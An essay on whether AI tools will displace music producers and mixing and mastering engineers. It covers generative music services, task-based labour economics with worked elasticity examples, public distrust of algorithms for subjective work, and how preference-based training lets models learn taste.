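# Will AI replace music producers, audio engineers and other creative professionals?

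## Music production work, AI tools and what replacement means

Creative professionals are people who make music, images, text or performances for a living. Since about 2022, companies have released artificial intelligence (AI) systems that produce illustrations, articles, voices and whole songs from a short written instruction, for far less than a person would charge. Many creative professionals fear that AI will take their work. Others think creative work depends too much on taste to be automated, or that AI will change their daily work without eliminating their jobs.

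Music production is a convenient case to study because several distinct jobs go into a recording before its release, and companies now sell AI software for most of them.

### From demo to release

A music producer directs how a recording is written, arranged, performed and finished. A singer might hire one to turn a demo, such as a rough phone recording of her voice and guitar, into a release. The producer might cut the second verse, raise the tempo, bring in a drummer and decide which of nine vocal takes to keep. In hip hop and electronic music, the producer often composes most of the instrumental part as well. The singer, or her record label if she has one, usually pays the producer a fee per song or album, often with a share of the royalties.

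The recording engineer runs the session, choosing and placing microphones, setting levels, and recording each instrument on its own track. Engineers charge by the hour, the day or the project. Some work for a studio, while the self-employed contract with studios or run their own recording business, according to Vault's careers guide *Employment prospects*.

A recording session can produce dozens of separate tracks, which the mixing engineer combines into one balanced whole. Vanka, Safi and colleagues describe this job as both technical and creative in *Adoption of AI Technology in the Music Mixing Workflow* (2023). Equalisation raises or lowers chosen frequency bands, for example to stop the bass guitar from drowning out the kick drum. Compression narrows the gap between loud and quiet moments, and panning places each sound between left and right. The engineer uses these tools to realise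 the artist's idea of the song. Artists tend to express that idea in notes like "the vocal should feel closer", so a mix normally goes through a few rounds of revision. Mixing engineers mostly charge per song.

The mastering engineer works last, processing the finished mix as a whole, mainly for loudness and tone, so that the song sounds good beside others on a playlist and through cheap earphones. Mastering engineers, too, usually charge per song, but less than mixing engineers do.

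That is how a well-funded recording works, but one person with a laptop and a digital audio workstation (DAW), a program for recording, editing and mixing, can do all four jobs in a bedroom, and many do. Vanka and colleagues place "pro-ams" between amateurs and professionals. Pro-ams work to professional standards but mostly don't make a living from mixing, which makes lost work harder to count. If a pro-am stops getting $50 to mix a friend's song, the loss is unlikely to show up in employment statistics.

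The official numbers are coarse even for full-time professionals. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 16,900 sound engineering technicians in 2024. They belong to a wider group of 146,100 broadcast, sound and video technicians, of whom 12% were self-employed. The group includes television station employees, so that share is a poor guide to music studios, where freelancing is probably much more common. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021* defines sound engineering technicians' work as operating equipment to record, mix, edit or reproduce sound, for anything from music to podcasts and sporting events. If every mastering engineer lost half their clients while podcasting grew, the total number of technicians might not change. The definition also excludes producers who direct sessions but don't operate the equipment.

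### Assistive and generative tools

An assistive tool does or suggests part of a job while a person decides the result. The idea dates back to 1975, when Dan Dugan showed the Audio Engineering Society a system that mixed microphones automatically to reduce feedback, according to Vanka and colleagues. Most newer tools use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from large numbers of examples.

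Noise removal software estimates which part of a recording is hiss, hum or room echo and subtracts it. Stem separation splits a finished song into its parts, usually vocals, drums, bass and everything else, so that a musician can remix an old recording or practise with the guitar part removed. Moises (2026), whose app is best known for stem separation, reports 80 million users. That is a publicity figure, but even a tenth of it would be hundreds of times the number of sound engineers in the United States, so nearly all of these users must be musicians and hobbyists. Automatic equalisers compare a track with a target and propose settings, which the engineer can accept or change. Automatic mastering takes a finished mix and returns a louder, tonally adjusted version within minutes.

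Automatic mixing is harder to classify because the same software can assist an engineer or replace one, depending on who uses it. Vanka and colleagues distinguish it from assistive tools and define it as any system that can create a mix from the raw tracks. The company RoEx sells such a system as a service. An engineer can treat the output as a rough draft, while the singer with the demo can upload her tracks and accept the mix without ever calling an engineer.

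Quality was still a serious obstacle in 2023, when Vanka and colleagues wrote that AI models often struggled to produce audio good enough for professionals. Some of that complaint has survived. Inglis, in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, reported on a survey of almost 1,200 music creators, in which more than a quarter said the AI tools they had tried were not yet good enough for professional use. (Sonarworks, which sells an AI voice product, commissioned the survey.)

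A generative tool produces a finished song, image or text from a short instruction. The two best-known music tools are Suno and Udio, and by late 2026 they had become quite different.

Suno released its current models on September 9, 2026. According to Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026), the main model, v6, accepts text, audio, images and video as starting points. A user can ask in plain language for a change to one part of an existing song, such as a chorus sung by a gospel choir, and the rest stays as it was. The user can also replace a single word of the lyric, or isolate a guitar riff and have the software build a beat around it. A second model, v6-wild, gives less predictable results. Both require a paid account, while a faster version, v6-mini, is open to everyone. Udio already let paying subscribers regenerate a chosen passage of a song in 2024, but Suno presents the plain-language request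 as new. Revision on request is a large part of what a producer or mixing engineer sells, so the editing features probably matter more for their work than further improvements in sound.

Yildirim (2026) reported in *AI Song Generator Suno Releases New Model Developed With Warner Music* that Suno developed its v6 model with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe while Universal and Sony were still suing it over the use of their recordings. Suno's settlement with Warner requires it to retire all its older models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. Any listening test of Suno's music from before September 2026 therefore used models that the company is withdrawing.

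Udio launched in April 2024 as a direct competitor. In October 2025 it settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal, and the two companies announced a new platform, trained on licensed music, for 2026. In the meantime, users' creations would stay inside a "walled garden", according to PPC Land's *Udio settles copyright lawsuit, partners with Universal Music Group*. Udio's *A New Era of Music* told customers that downloads would stop that day. The company was still running in July 2026, when it added copy protection to its streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). In September, ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) described the joint platform as still in development. An advertising agency or a singer who wants a release can't use a song that has to stay on the website,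 so licensing terms like these limit how far Udio can compete with a hired producer, however good its models are.

The line between assistive and generative tools is blurring as generative tools gain editing functions. Suno also sells Suno Studio, a DAW that runs in the browser. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026) lists ordinary editing functions the company added that October: better detection of the first beat of a bar, stretching a clip to fit the tempo, and curved fades. A producer can now generate a string part, trim it by hand and lay it under a real vocal in a single program, so a person still decides the result but doesn't need to hire a string player.

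### Five meanings of replacement

People who argue about whether AI will "replace" engineers often mean different things by the word. Suppose a city has 100 mixing engineers, who each take in $40,000 a year by mixing 80 songs at $500 a song. Then a good automatic mixing service becomes available. The invented figures below show five things that could happen.

| Outcome | The engineers afterwards | Where it would show |
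|---|---|---|
| The occupation disappears | Nobody pays for mixing any more | Employment falls to zero |
| Fewer people find work | 60 engineers, still with 80 songs each at $500 | Employment, job advertisements |
| The same people earn less per job | 100 engineers with 80 songs each, at $300 | Fees and incomes; employment stays flat |
| Beginners cannot get in | Almost 100 engineers, but two newcomers a year instead of ten | Ages and first jobs; total employment only after years |
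| The tasks change | 100 engineers with the same songs and fees, who spend less time on clean-up and more with the artist | Interviews, records of working time |

Three of the five leave the number of engineers almost unchanged, at least for a while. An engineer whose income has dropped from $40,000 to $24,000 is still counted as an engineer. Losses are especially hard to count among freelancers paid by the project, because they rarely lose a job on a definite date and instead get fewer calls or hear from a client what the website charges.

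Displacement means that a person loses paid work because AI now does it. This includes losing fees or a way into the profession, as well as losing a job. In a role shift, the last row of the table, the mix of tasks changes but the job continues. Both can happen in the same studio. When Vanka and colleagues asked engineers which functions they would most like software to take over, the most common answer was mix preparation, which includes chores such as importing the session and labelling and grouping tracks. For an established engineer, handing these chores to software is a welcome role shift. But studios have traditionally given them to assistants, who learned the trade by being in the room. If software does the chores, studios may have less reason to have an assistant there.

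If AI displaces music professionals, much of that displacement will probably come from clients using AI for work they used to pay a professional to do. But the number of people using an AI tool is a poor guide to the number of jobs lost to it, because some users may never have hired a professional. One amateur in the forum discussions that Vanka and colleagues collected was happy with a mix or master that was "90% listenable". If that person would never have hired an engineer, no engineer lost a fee. The automatic mix may even create work, since a hobbyist who starts releasing songs could later want a better mix.

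### Exposure and difference-in-differences

Researchers measuring AI's effect on jobs usually begin with exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is seen doing. They break the occupation into tasks and ask whether AI can do each one. Suppose mixing a song takes ten hours: two on preparation and clean-up, three on a rough balance and corrective equalisation, three on creative effects, and two on talking to the artist and making revisions. If software could do the first five hours of work, the exposure is 50%. If usage records show that engineers hand over only the preparation and clean-up, it is 20%. Both figures are legitimate but can differ widely, so it helps to check which kind a study reports.

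Estimates of a job's exposure to AI also depend on which tasks the rater considers. *Sound Engineering Technicians*, an Arizona State University careers page, lists the occupation's tasks by how often they come up, starting with conferring with producers and performers about the sound they want. A rater who thinks of the job mainly as equalisation and compression will rate it as more exposed than one who starts from that list.

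A job can be highly exposed to AI without disappearing. Exposure doesn't account for whether clients trust the software, whether engineers use the time saved to take on more songs, or whether cheaper mixing leads people to order more of it. To estimate how AI has affected jobs, researchers commonly use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one.

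In the same example, suppose clients advertise for freelancers on a website. Before the automatic mixing service arrives, the site carries 1,000 advertisements a month for mixing and 500 for live concert sound, a job with an exposure of perhaps 10%. A year later it carries 800 for mixing and 450 for live sound. Mixing has fallen by 20%, but AI doesn't explain the whole fall, because live sound has also fallen by 10% and hardly anyone automated it. Perhaps the economy was weak, or clients moved to a rival site. The estimate of AI's effect is the difference between the two changes, 10 percentage points. If mixing had fallen by only 10%, the site would have carried 900 advertisements for it, so the estimated loss to AI is about 100 advertisements a month.

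The comparison assumes that mixing and live sound work would have changed in the same way without AI. A boom in festivals would prop up live sound and make the damage to mixing look larger than it was. If mixing engineers who lost clients started offering live sound at lower prices, AI would have indirectly affected the comparison group too. If AI reduced work in both groups, the shared loss would be subtracted and the estimated effect would be too small. A count of advertisements also wouldn't show whether the fee in the remaining ones had dropped from $500 to $300.

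### The three claims

Vanka and colleagues name several reasons why producers and engineers are sceptical of AI tools, including fear of being replaced and doubt that machines can match people on subjective tasks, where competent judges can disagree because their tastes differ. But if machines can't do the work, producers and engineers should have little to fear, unless clients will settle for something worse.

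The first claim to test is that AI will displace these workers. If it is right, paid work, fees or openings for beginners should shrink in the kinds of creative work more exposed to AI, relative to the less exposed kinds. Changes in how people work in the studio would not be enough to confirm it.

Another claim is that subjective work is safe. This is true only if listeners and clients can hear the difference between AI and human work, or at least care which they are getting, and care enough to pay for human work. Blind tests, in which the judges do not know who or what made each item, help show whether people can hear a difference, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone will pay.

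The last claim is that the tools only shift roles. In *Dream Machine*, a book on AI and the creative industries, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) express this as a conviction that AI amplifies human creativity and is no substitute for it. Woodbridge runs a studio that uses these tools in production, so he knows the work at first hand, but as someone who already has a studio. Even plenty of evidence that tasks are changing would not prove the claim, because "only" implies that employment, fees and entry into the trade hold up while tasks change.

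## What automating some tasks does to a job

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask what happens to the rest when machines take over some of them. The standard version of this task model comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their model, a profession can grow or shrink as its tasks shift, so the useful question is what determines whether it grows or shrinks.

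### The task model

For each task, a firm uses a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. But the tasks can't replace one another. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car factory, where good welding doesn't make up for missing brakes. Similarly, cleaning up a vocal doesn't help a mix if the bass guitar drowns it out.

When software takes over a task, workers lose the hours they spent on it, which is the displacement effect. But the product also becomes cheaper to make. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) calls this the productivity effect and weighs it against the lost work opportunities. If customers buy more because the price falls, there is more work in the tasks that people still do.

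In the longer term, new tasks can appear that people do better than machines, such as flying drones or writing apps. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement. New tasks often pay well because few people have the skills yet, according to research by David Autor and colleagues described in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* For example, an engineer who became good at repairing AI-generated songs might earn more until others learned to do it.

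The basic model compares the economy before and after a change and skips the time in between. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that it assumes displaced workers move smoothly into other work, perhaps at lower pay, when they may spend months unemployed or find that their skills don't fit.

### Expert tasks and weak links

The model so far treats all lost hours alike. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on workers depends on whether automation removes the easy or the hard part of a job. If it removes the easy part, the remaining work demands more skill, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If it removes the hard part, more people can do the job and its pay falls.

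Their main example is a pair of office jobs that computers changed a great deal. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Stock and inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The same pattern held across 303 occupations. (To rate the difficulty of tasks, Autor and Thompson used the vocabulary of their descriptions, counting rare words that belong to one specialised field as a sign of expertise.)

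Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote another possible explanation for the accounting clerks' decline. The clerks may have become so productive that employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price, which may not hold for creative work.

Mixing includes both kinds of task. Importing and labelling tracks is easy, so software that does only this should lead to fewer engineers with higher pay. Balancing the tracks and correcting their frequencies takes years of practice. If software does that well enough, mixing could change as taxi driving did when satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets unnecessary. Thompson told MIT Sloan that this led to lower wages but many more drivers.

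In some jobs, every task must go well for the product to be worth anything. Economists call these O-ring jobs, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) assumes that the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole product, and that workers divide a fixed amount of time among the tasks that aren't automated. Under these assumptions, automating one task gives workers more time for the others, so they do them better.

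In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas assumes that the quality of each manual task is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over k of n equal tasks, the product improves as long as the ratio of the machine's quality to the worker's old quality is above ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k).

Suppose a ten-hour mix consists of five tasks of two hours each, and software takes over two of them. The engineer now has 3 hours and 20 minutes for each of the other three, so the mix would come out better as long as the software did its two tasks more than about 46% as well as the engineer used to (0.6^1.5). That is hard to believe, because it assumes that 67% more time on a vocal makes it 67% better, when most engineers would probably run out of useful things to do well before that. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, and Gans and Goldfarb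 conclude that measures of exposure that just add up tasks will overstate displacement in jobs of this kind. Workers' income can even rise while a machine does part of their job.

This protection lasts only while some essential task still needs a person. Imas points out that a firm gains much more from automating the last human task in a job than from automating one of twenty, because automating the last one lets it stop paying the worker. Jobs with few tasks are therefore at greater risk. By that reasoning, a mastering engineer, who works only on the finished mix, is at greater risk than a producer. One reader of Imas's essay concluded that other workers in O-ring jobs may also be at risk, becoming more and more valuable until their last task is automated and then losing their jobs almost overnight.

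### A mixing engineer's arithmetic

An engineer who saves four hours on a mix can spend them on the same song, as Gans and Goldfarb assume, or charge less and take on more songs.

In the invented city of 100 mixing engineers, each engineer mixes 80 songs a year at $500 a song. A mix takes ten hours, so an engineer earns $50 an hour. Software now does the two hours of preparation and clean-up, and two of the three hours of rough balance and corrective equalisation, which leaves the engineer with six hours of work per mix. If the software costs almost nothing and competition forces engineers to pass on the whole saving, the price of a mix falls by 40% to $300, and engineers still earn $50 an hour.

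The effect on total work depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If this elasticity, e, is constant, cutting the price to 0.6 of its old level multiplies the number of songs by 0.6^(−e). Each song takes 0.6 of the old hours, so total paid hours change by a factor of 0.6 × 0.6^(−e), or 0.6^(1−e). Since the hourly rate hasn't changed, the engineers' total income changes by the same factor.

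Not all of those songs will go to an engineer, because clients who can now get an automatic mix may stop hiring anyone. Suppose 30% of clients do. Suppose also that 25 newcomers start mixing professionally because the software now does some of the work that used to need a trained ear.

| Elasticity of demand | Songs a year (before: 8,000) | Paid hours, relative to before | Paid hours after 30% of clients leave | Income per engineer with 125 engineers (before: $40,000) |
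|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,300 | 0.77 | 0.54 | $17,400 |
| 1 | 13,300 | 1.00 | 0.70 | $22,400 |
| 1.5 | 17,200 | 1.29 | 0.90 | $28,900 |

The software saves the same four hours in every row. If no clients switch to self-service, the profession loses 23% of its work at an elasticity of 0.5 and gains 29% at an elasticity of 1.5. Knowing that engineers work faster therefore isn't enough to predict whether total work will rise or fall. At an elasticity of 1.5, it rises only if fewer than about 23% of clients switch. If 30% switch, the elasticity would have to be about 1.7 to keep total hours unchanged.

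In the bottom row, one of the original 100 engineers could truthfully tell an interviewer that AI has changed her tasks but not taken her job. She still spends five hours per song on creative effects and conversations with artists, but each song now takes her six hours instead of ten. She mixes 96 songs a year instead of 80, yet her income has fallen by more than a quarter, and her profession has lost a tenth of its paid hours. An employment survey would still show 25% more mixing engineers.

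The assumption about price matters as much as the elasticity. Suppose the software costs $180 per song, so that the price of a mix falls only from $500 to $480. At an elasticity of 1.5, clients order just 6% more songs. Each still takes only six hours, so total paid hours fall by 36%. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation", in which the machine is good enough to replace the worker but too expensive or mediocre to make the product much cheaper. Some engineers will keep charging $500 for six hours' work for a while, but that price may be hard to keep. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) found in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* that after ChatGPT came out, price began to matter more to clients on the freelance site Upwork in AI-exposed kinds of work.

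The time saving in the example is also rather large. Doing ten hours' work in six means producing 67% more per hour. Most experiments in real workplaces find gains of 15–30%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A 30% gain would shrink both the losses and the gains in the table. At an elasticity of 1.5, for example, total hours would rise by 14% instead of 29%, and a smaller loss of clients would cancel the increase.

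Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made an optimistic version of the argument in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), replies that this may happen, but that in law, for instance, there might instead be less work and fewer lawyers to do it. If the remaining tenth of the job takes as long as it did before, clients would have to order ten times as much to keep everyone fully occupied.

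A high elasticity helps less if AI can also take the new work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill a position with a person or an AI worker. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the mixing formula gives a gain in hours, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. It barely rose at elasticities of 4 and 8, because firms grew enough to absorb the AI workers without replacing people. AI ended up with about a third of the work in each case. At 1.5, most of the lost jobs came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, so if a real market behaved like this, beginners would be affected first.

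Job advertisements suggest that tasks and hiring change together. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) sampled 9.4 million US advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025 and estimated the jobs' exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could speed up. Average exposure fell from the third quarter of 2023. Employers' shift in hiring away from more exposed jobs explained 52% of that fall, changes to the tasks within similar jobs explained 39%, and the combination of the two explained the rest. This shift in hiring doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs overall.

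### How strongly demand responds to price

Optimists often appeal to the Jevons paradox. When steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, people found so many new uses for them that total coal consumption rose. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for an occupation to grow in the same way. Demand must be elastic, and the human part of the work must be hard to replace with technology. The mixing example meets the first condition, with an elasticity of 1.5, but fails the second because some clients leave for self-service.

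We found no published estimate of the elasticity of demand for mixing, illustration or copywriting. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said of consumer demand elasticities in general, "We don't know what they are."

*Market Power and Artificial Intelligence Work on Online Labour Markets* (Duch-Brown, Gomez-Herrera and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to an estimate. It covers 428,484 projects posted between 2014 and 2016 on PeoplePerHour, a freelance site where design and web development made up about half of the projects. When the site began to require clients to say what level of experience they wanted, the elasticity of demand for labour rose by 0.007 or 0.072, depending on the method. That change is too small to help decide between elasticities of 0.5 and 1.5. The study also combines design with unrelated work such as sales and marketing support, and it predates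 generative AI by several years.

Mixing's share of the cost of a release helps in guessing how much demand will respond to a lower price. Suppose a record label spends $10,000 on releasing a song, including $500 for mixing. A 40% cut in the price of mixing saves the label 2% of its budget. Even if it responded by releasing 4% more songs, the elasticity of its demand for mixing would be only about 0.1. For a hobbyist who records at home, the $500 may be almost the entire cost of a release, so a lower price could easily double the number of songs she sends to an engineer.

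Hobbyists are also the clients most likely to be happy with an automatic mix, so the people who make demand elastic are probably largely the same people who leave for self-service. The bottom row of the table, which combines high elasticity with a loss of only 30% of clients, is therefore rather optimistic for music.

### What stays scarce

If mixing gets cheaper and clients don't buy much more of it, they have money left over for other things. Some economists think much of this money will go to work where the human is part of what the customer is paying for.

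In *What will be scarce?*, Imas compares AI to the machinery that changed farming. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap, and people could only eat so much, so they spent the rest of their growing incomes on manufactured goods and then on services. Imas expects AI to make many other products cheap too. Spending would then move to what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of the value, as with teachers, therapists, live performers and makers of handmade goods. In an experiment he cites, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one.

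The economist Philip Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that, in theory, even a weak taste for human work could be enough for it to end up with most spending. Suppose people's satisfaction is 10(1 − exp(−K)) + (1 − exp(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction in total, but each additional unit adds less than the last. With one unit of each, human work receives about 9% of spending. If L stays at one, human work's share rises to 52% with five units of machine-made goods and 99% with ten.

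Trammell nevertheless expects this not to happen, because people keep inventing new things to buy. In the interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago trying to predict the effects of automation. The economist might have reasoned that people would soon have all the yogurt, yurts and horses they could want, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers is still negligible. Human performances also take time to enjoy, and as the alternatives get better, people give up more by spending an hour at a concert.

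Current figures support Trammell's view, at least for the arts. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the US economy, slightly less than mining, and the sector's wages come to under 0.6%. Imas answers that performers are the wrong example, because he has in mind a much larger group that includes education, care and hospitality, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans. His argument may well hold for human work in general, but it offers little reassurance to experienced mixing engineers.

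Lasting demand for human music could also pay very few people. Trammell mentions the possibility that only a few top entertainers keep a significant income. City AM's *The economics of superstars* recounts the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 explanation of why this tends to happen. Most people prefer the slightly better performer, and one recording can serve them all, so a small difference in quality can become an enormous difference in sales.

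The print experiment also applies poorly to recorded music. Imas told Patel that the price of the human-made print dropped a lot when bidders learned there were 500 copies, and a song on a streaming service has no limit on copies. Concerts and commissioned pieces are much more like the single print. The relational part of a mixing engineer's job is the time spent with the artist, and a singer might keep paying for that even if software did everything else. Listeners who want a human singer rarely know who mixed the song, so their preference helps the engineer only if the singer wants a human engineer too.

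## The argument that subjective work cannot be automated

The mixing arithmetic assumed that software can balance tracks and correct their frequencies well enough for people to pay for the result. Many producers and engineers doubt that, because they think mixing depends too much on taste. They rarely spell the argument out, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Software can learn to do a task well only if there is a correct answer to check its attempts against.
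2. Competent judges disagree about what makes a good mix, so mixing has no correct answer.
3. Software therefore can't learn to mix well.
4. Clients want good mixes, so they will keep paying people to make them.

The second premise is only partly true, because there are many ways to get a mix wrong even if there is no single right way to do it. Two engineers may disagree about how much echo a voice needs, but neither would let the bass guitar drown it out or leave in a loud click. The last step is also doubtful, since some clients will accept a mediocre mix if it is cheap enough. But most of the disagreement is about the first premise, which is less plausible than it used to be.

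### Rules that nobody can write down

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how easily computers could take over 702 occupations. They treated creative intelligence as one of the main barriers. A computer can easily produce something new, for example by stringing notes together at random. But they argued that a programmer would have to state what makes one string of notes better than another, which is difficult because people's values differ and change over time. They therefore thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the following few decades.

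David Autor made a related argument in 2014 about tacit knowledge, which people use but can't explain. He named the problem after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that we know more than we can tell. A mixing engineer may hear at once that a vocal sits too far back but be unable to state a rule for how far forward it should be. A programmer can't write that rule into software if the engineer can't state it. Autor also suggested that software could instead infer the rule from examples.

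Tacit knowledge is still one of several factors in newer estimates of what AI can automate. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scores about 19,000 work tasks on four factors: how much tacit knowledge they need, how much training data exists, how widely people differ in ability, and how far evolution has fitted the human brain to the task. Subjectivity is not one of the four. Music is a mixed case on these factors because it needs a lot of tacit knowledge, but there are tens of millions of recordings to learn from. Automatic mixing has less training data than song generation because artists publish their finished songs but rarely the separate tracks.

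### Distrust of algorithms in matters of taste

The public shares some of the engineers' doubts. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. In one of the experiments, which the same researchers describe in *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), people saw online advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm. Click rates were similar for financial advice (1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm), but for dating advice 2.1% clicked on the human and only 0.5% on the algorithm.

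How subjective a task seems depends partly on how someone describes it. In another of the experiments, participants could use an algorithm's help to predict a stock index. Those who had read that feelings and intuition drive share prices relied on the algorithm much less than those who had read that numerical indicators do (0.22 against 0.41 on the study's measure). The gap nearly closed, to 0.36 against 0.40, when participants had first read that algorithms can do "intuitive" things such as creating art and music.

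By 2025 most people had probably heard that AI can make music, but many still didn't want it to. Michel and Siegrist surveyed 923 adults in German-speaking Switzerland in March 2025 for *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (2026). Participants rated 17 tasks from 0 (completely subjective) to 100 (completely objective), and said how far AI should do each one, from 0 (only a human) to 100 (only AI). Composing a song averaged 33 on both scales, and programming software averaged 62 on both.

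Subjectivity was not the only thing that put people off. They rated delivering a court judgment as more objective than programming, yet wanted less AI in it than in any other task, presumably because a mistake could ruin someone's life. Across the 17 tasks, the correlation between objectivity and wanted AI involvement is only about 0.36. Among equally risky tasks the link is much stronger, and a task that people rated 10 points more objective got about 11 points more AI. With so few tasks, that is a rough estimate. (The paper's abstract gives the relationship the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

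None of this is evidence that machines do subjective work badly. According to Michel and Siegrist, Castelo and colleagues traced people's distrust of algorithms for subjective tasks mainly to a belief that algorithms are ineffective at them, so citing the distrust to support that belief would be circular.

The distrust also seems weaker once people have an answer in front of them. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) even found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, at least for numerical estimates, and participants in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice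 in a word association task* also favoured the algorithm's suggestions. These tasks are all more analytical than choosing a mix, so they show only that distrust isn't universal. Still, a singer who can hear an automatic mix before paying for it can judge the result directly, as Antoniou's participants could, unlike someone deciding whether to click on an advertisement.

### Four different claims

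"Too subjective to automate" can mean at least four things, and each would take different evidence to refute.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| There is no correct answer to train on | A model that gets better at a subjective task through training, in the opinion of the people it is meant to please |
| Machines lack feeling and intent | Listeners who don't know who made the music and find the AI's work just as moving |
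| Machines don't know the client and the context | Software that satisfies clients in as few rounds of revision as an engineer needs |
| The value lies in a human having made the work | Clients who know that AI made the work and pay just as much for it |

The claim about training is the only one that experience has already settled.

### How a model learns without correct answers

A model can learn a great deal by imitating examples, even when a task has no correct answers. To train an automatic mixer, a developer can collect the separate tracks of many songs and the mixes engineers made from them. The model mixes the tracks, a program measures how far the result is from the engineer's mix, and training adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

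Disagreement among engineers does complicate automation. If half of them would put a guitar on the far left and half on the far right, a model that minimises its average error may put it in the middle, which none of them would choose. Generative models largely avoid this by learning how likely each choice is and picking at random according to those probabilities, so the guitar ends up on the left about half the time.

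Imitation alone doesn't teach a model which mixes people like better, so developers also ask people to compare pairs. Most then use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two items have equal scores, each wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. A computer finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. Suppose mix A beats mix B in 73 out of 100 comparisons, and B beats mix C equally often. Then A's score is 1 above B's and 2 above C's, so the formula predicts that A would beat C about 88 times out of 100, even if nobody has compared them.

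The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score from the sound, so it can also score mixes nobody has heard. The mixing model produces many mixes, the reward model scores them, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people can train a system to do a task without defining what doing it well means. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose the better of two short video clips about 900 times, which took less than an hour.

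The method also works for music. For *MusicRL* (2024), Cideron and colleagues at Google collected 300,000 comparisons from users of a music generator and trained the generator on them. Human raters preferred the retrained version to the original. Sound quality and faithfulness to the user's request explained only part of their preferences, and they didn't have to name what else they were responding to.

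This removes the obstacle that Frey and Osborne described. They were right that nobody can write down what makes a song good, but people can say which of two songs they prefer, and a model can learn from those choices. When people disagree, the data is noisier but still useful. However, we can't determine from the formula how good the result can get.

### What the average leaves out

A Bradley-Terry score captures the taste that raters share. A score gap of 1 could mean that every listener leans slightly towards mix A, or that 73% of listeners love it and 27% hate it. The score is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a lot to an artist with a small, devoted audience.

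Optimising such a score can make everything sound alike. Suppose that 70 of 100 listeners prefer a polished mix of a song and 30 prefer a rough one. The polished mix then scores higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A model that only maximises the score will deliver the polished mix every time, even to the 30 listeners who prefer the rough one.

Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the standard version, training multiplies the odds of polished over rough by exp(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model produced both kinds of mix equally often and β is 1, 70% of the trained model's mixes will be polished, which matches the audience's preferences. If β is 0.1, 99.98% will be. So learning from preferences does not have to lead to sameness, but a developer who wants to win as many comparisons as possible has a reason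 to set β low. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of training made language models' answers less varied.

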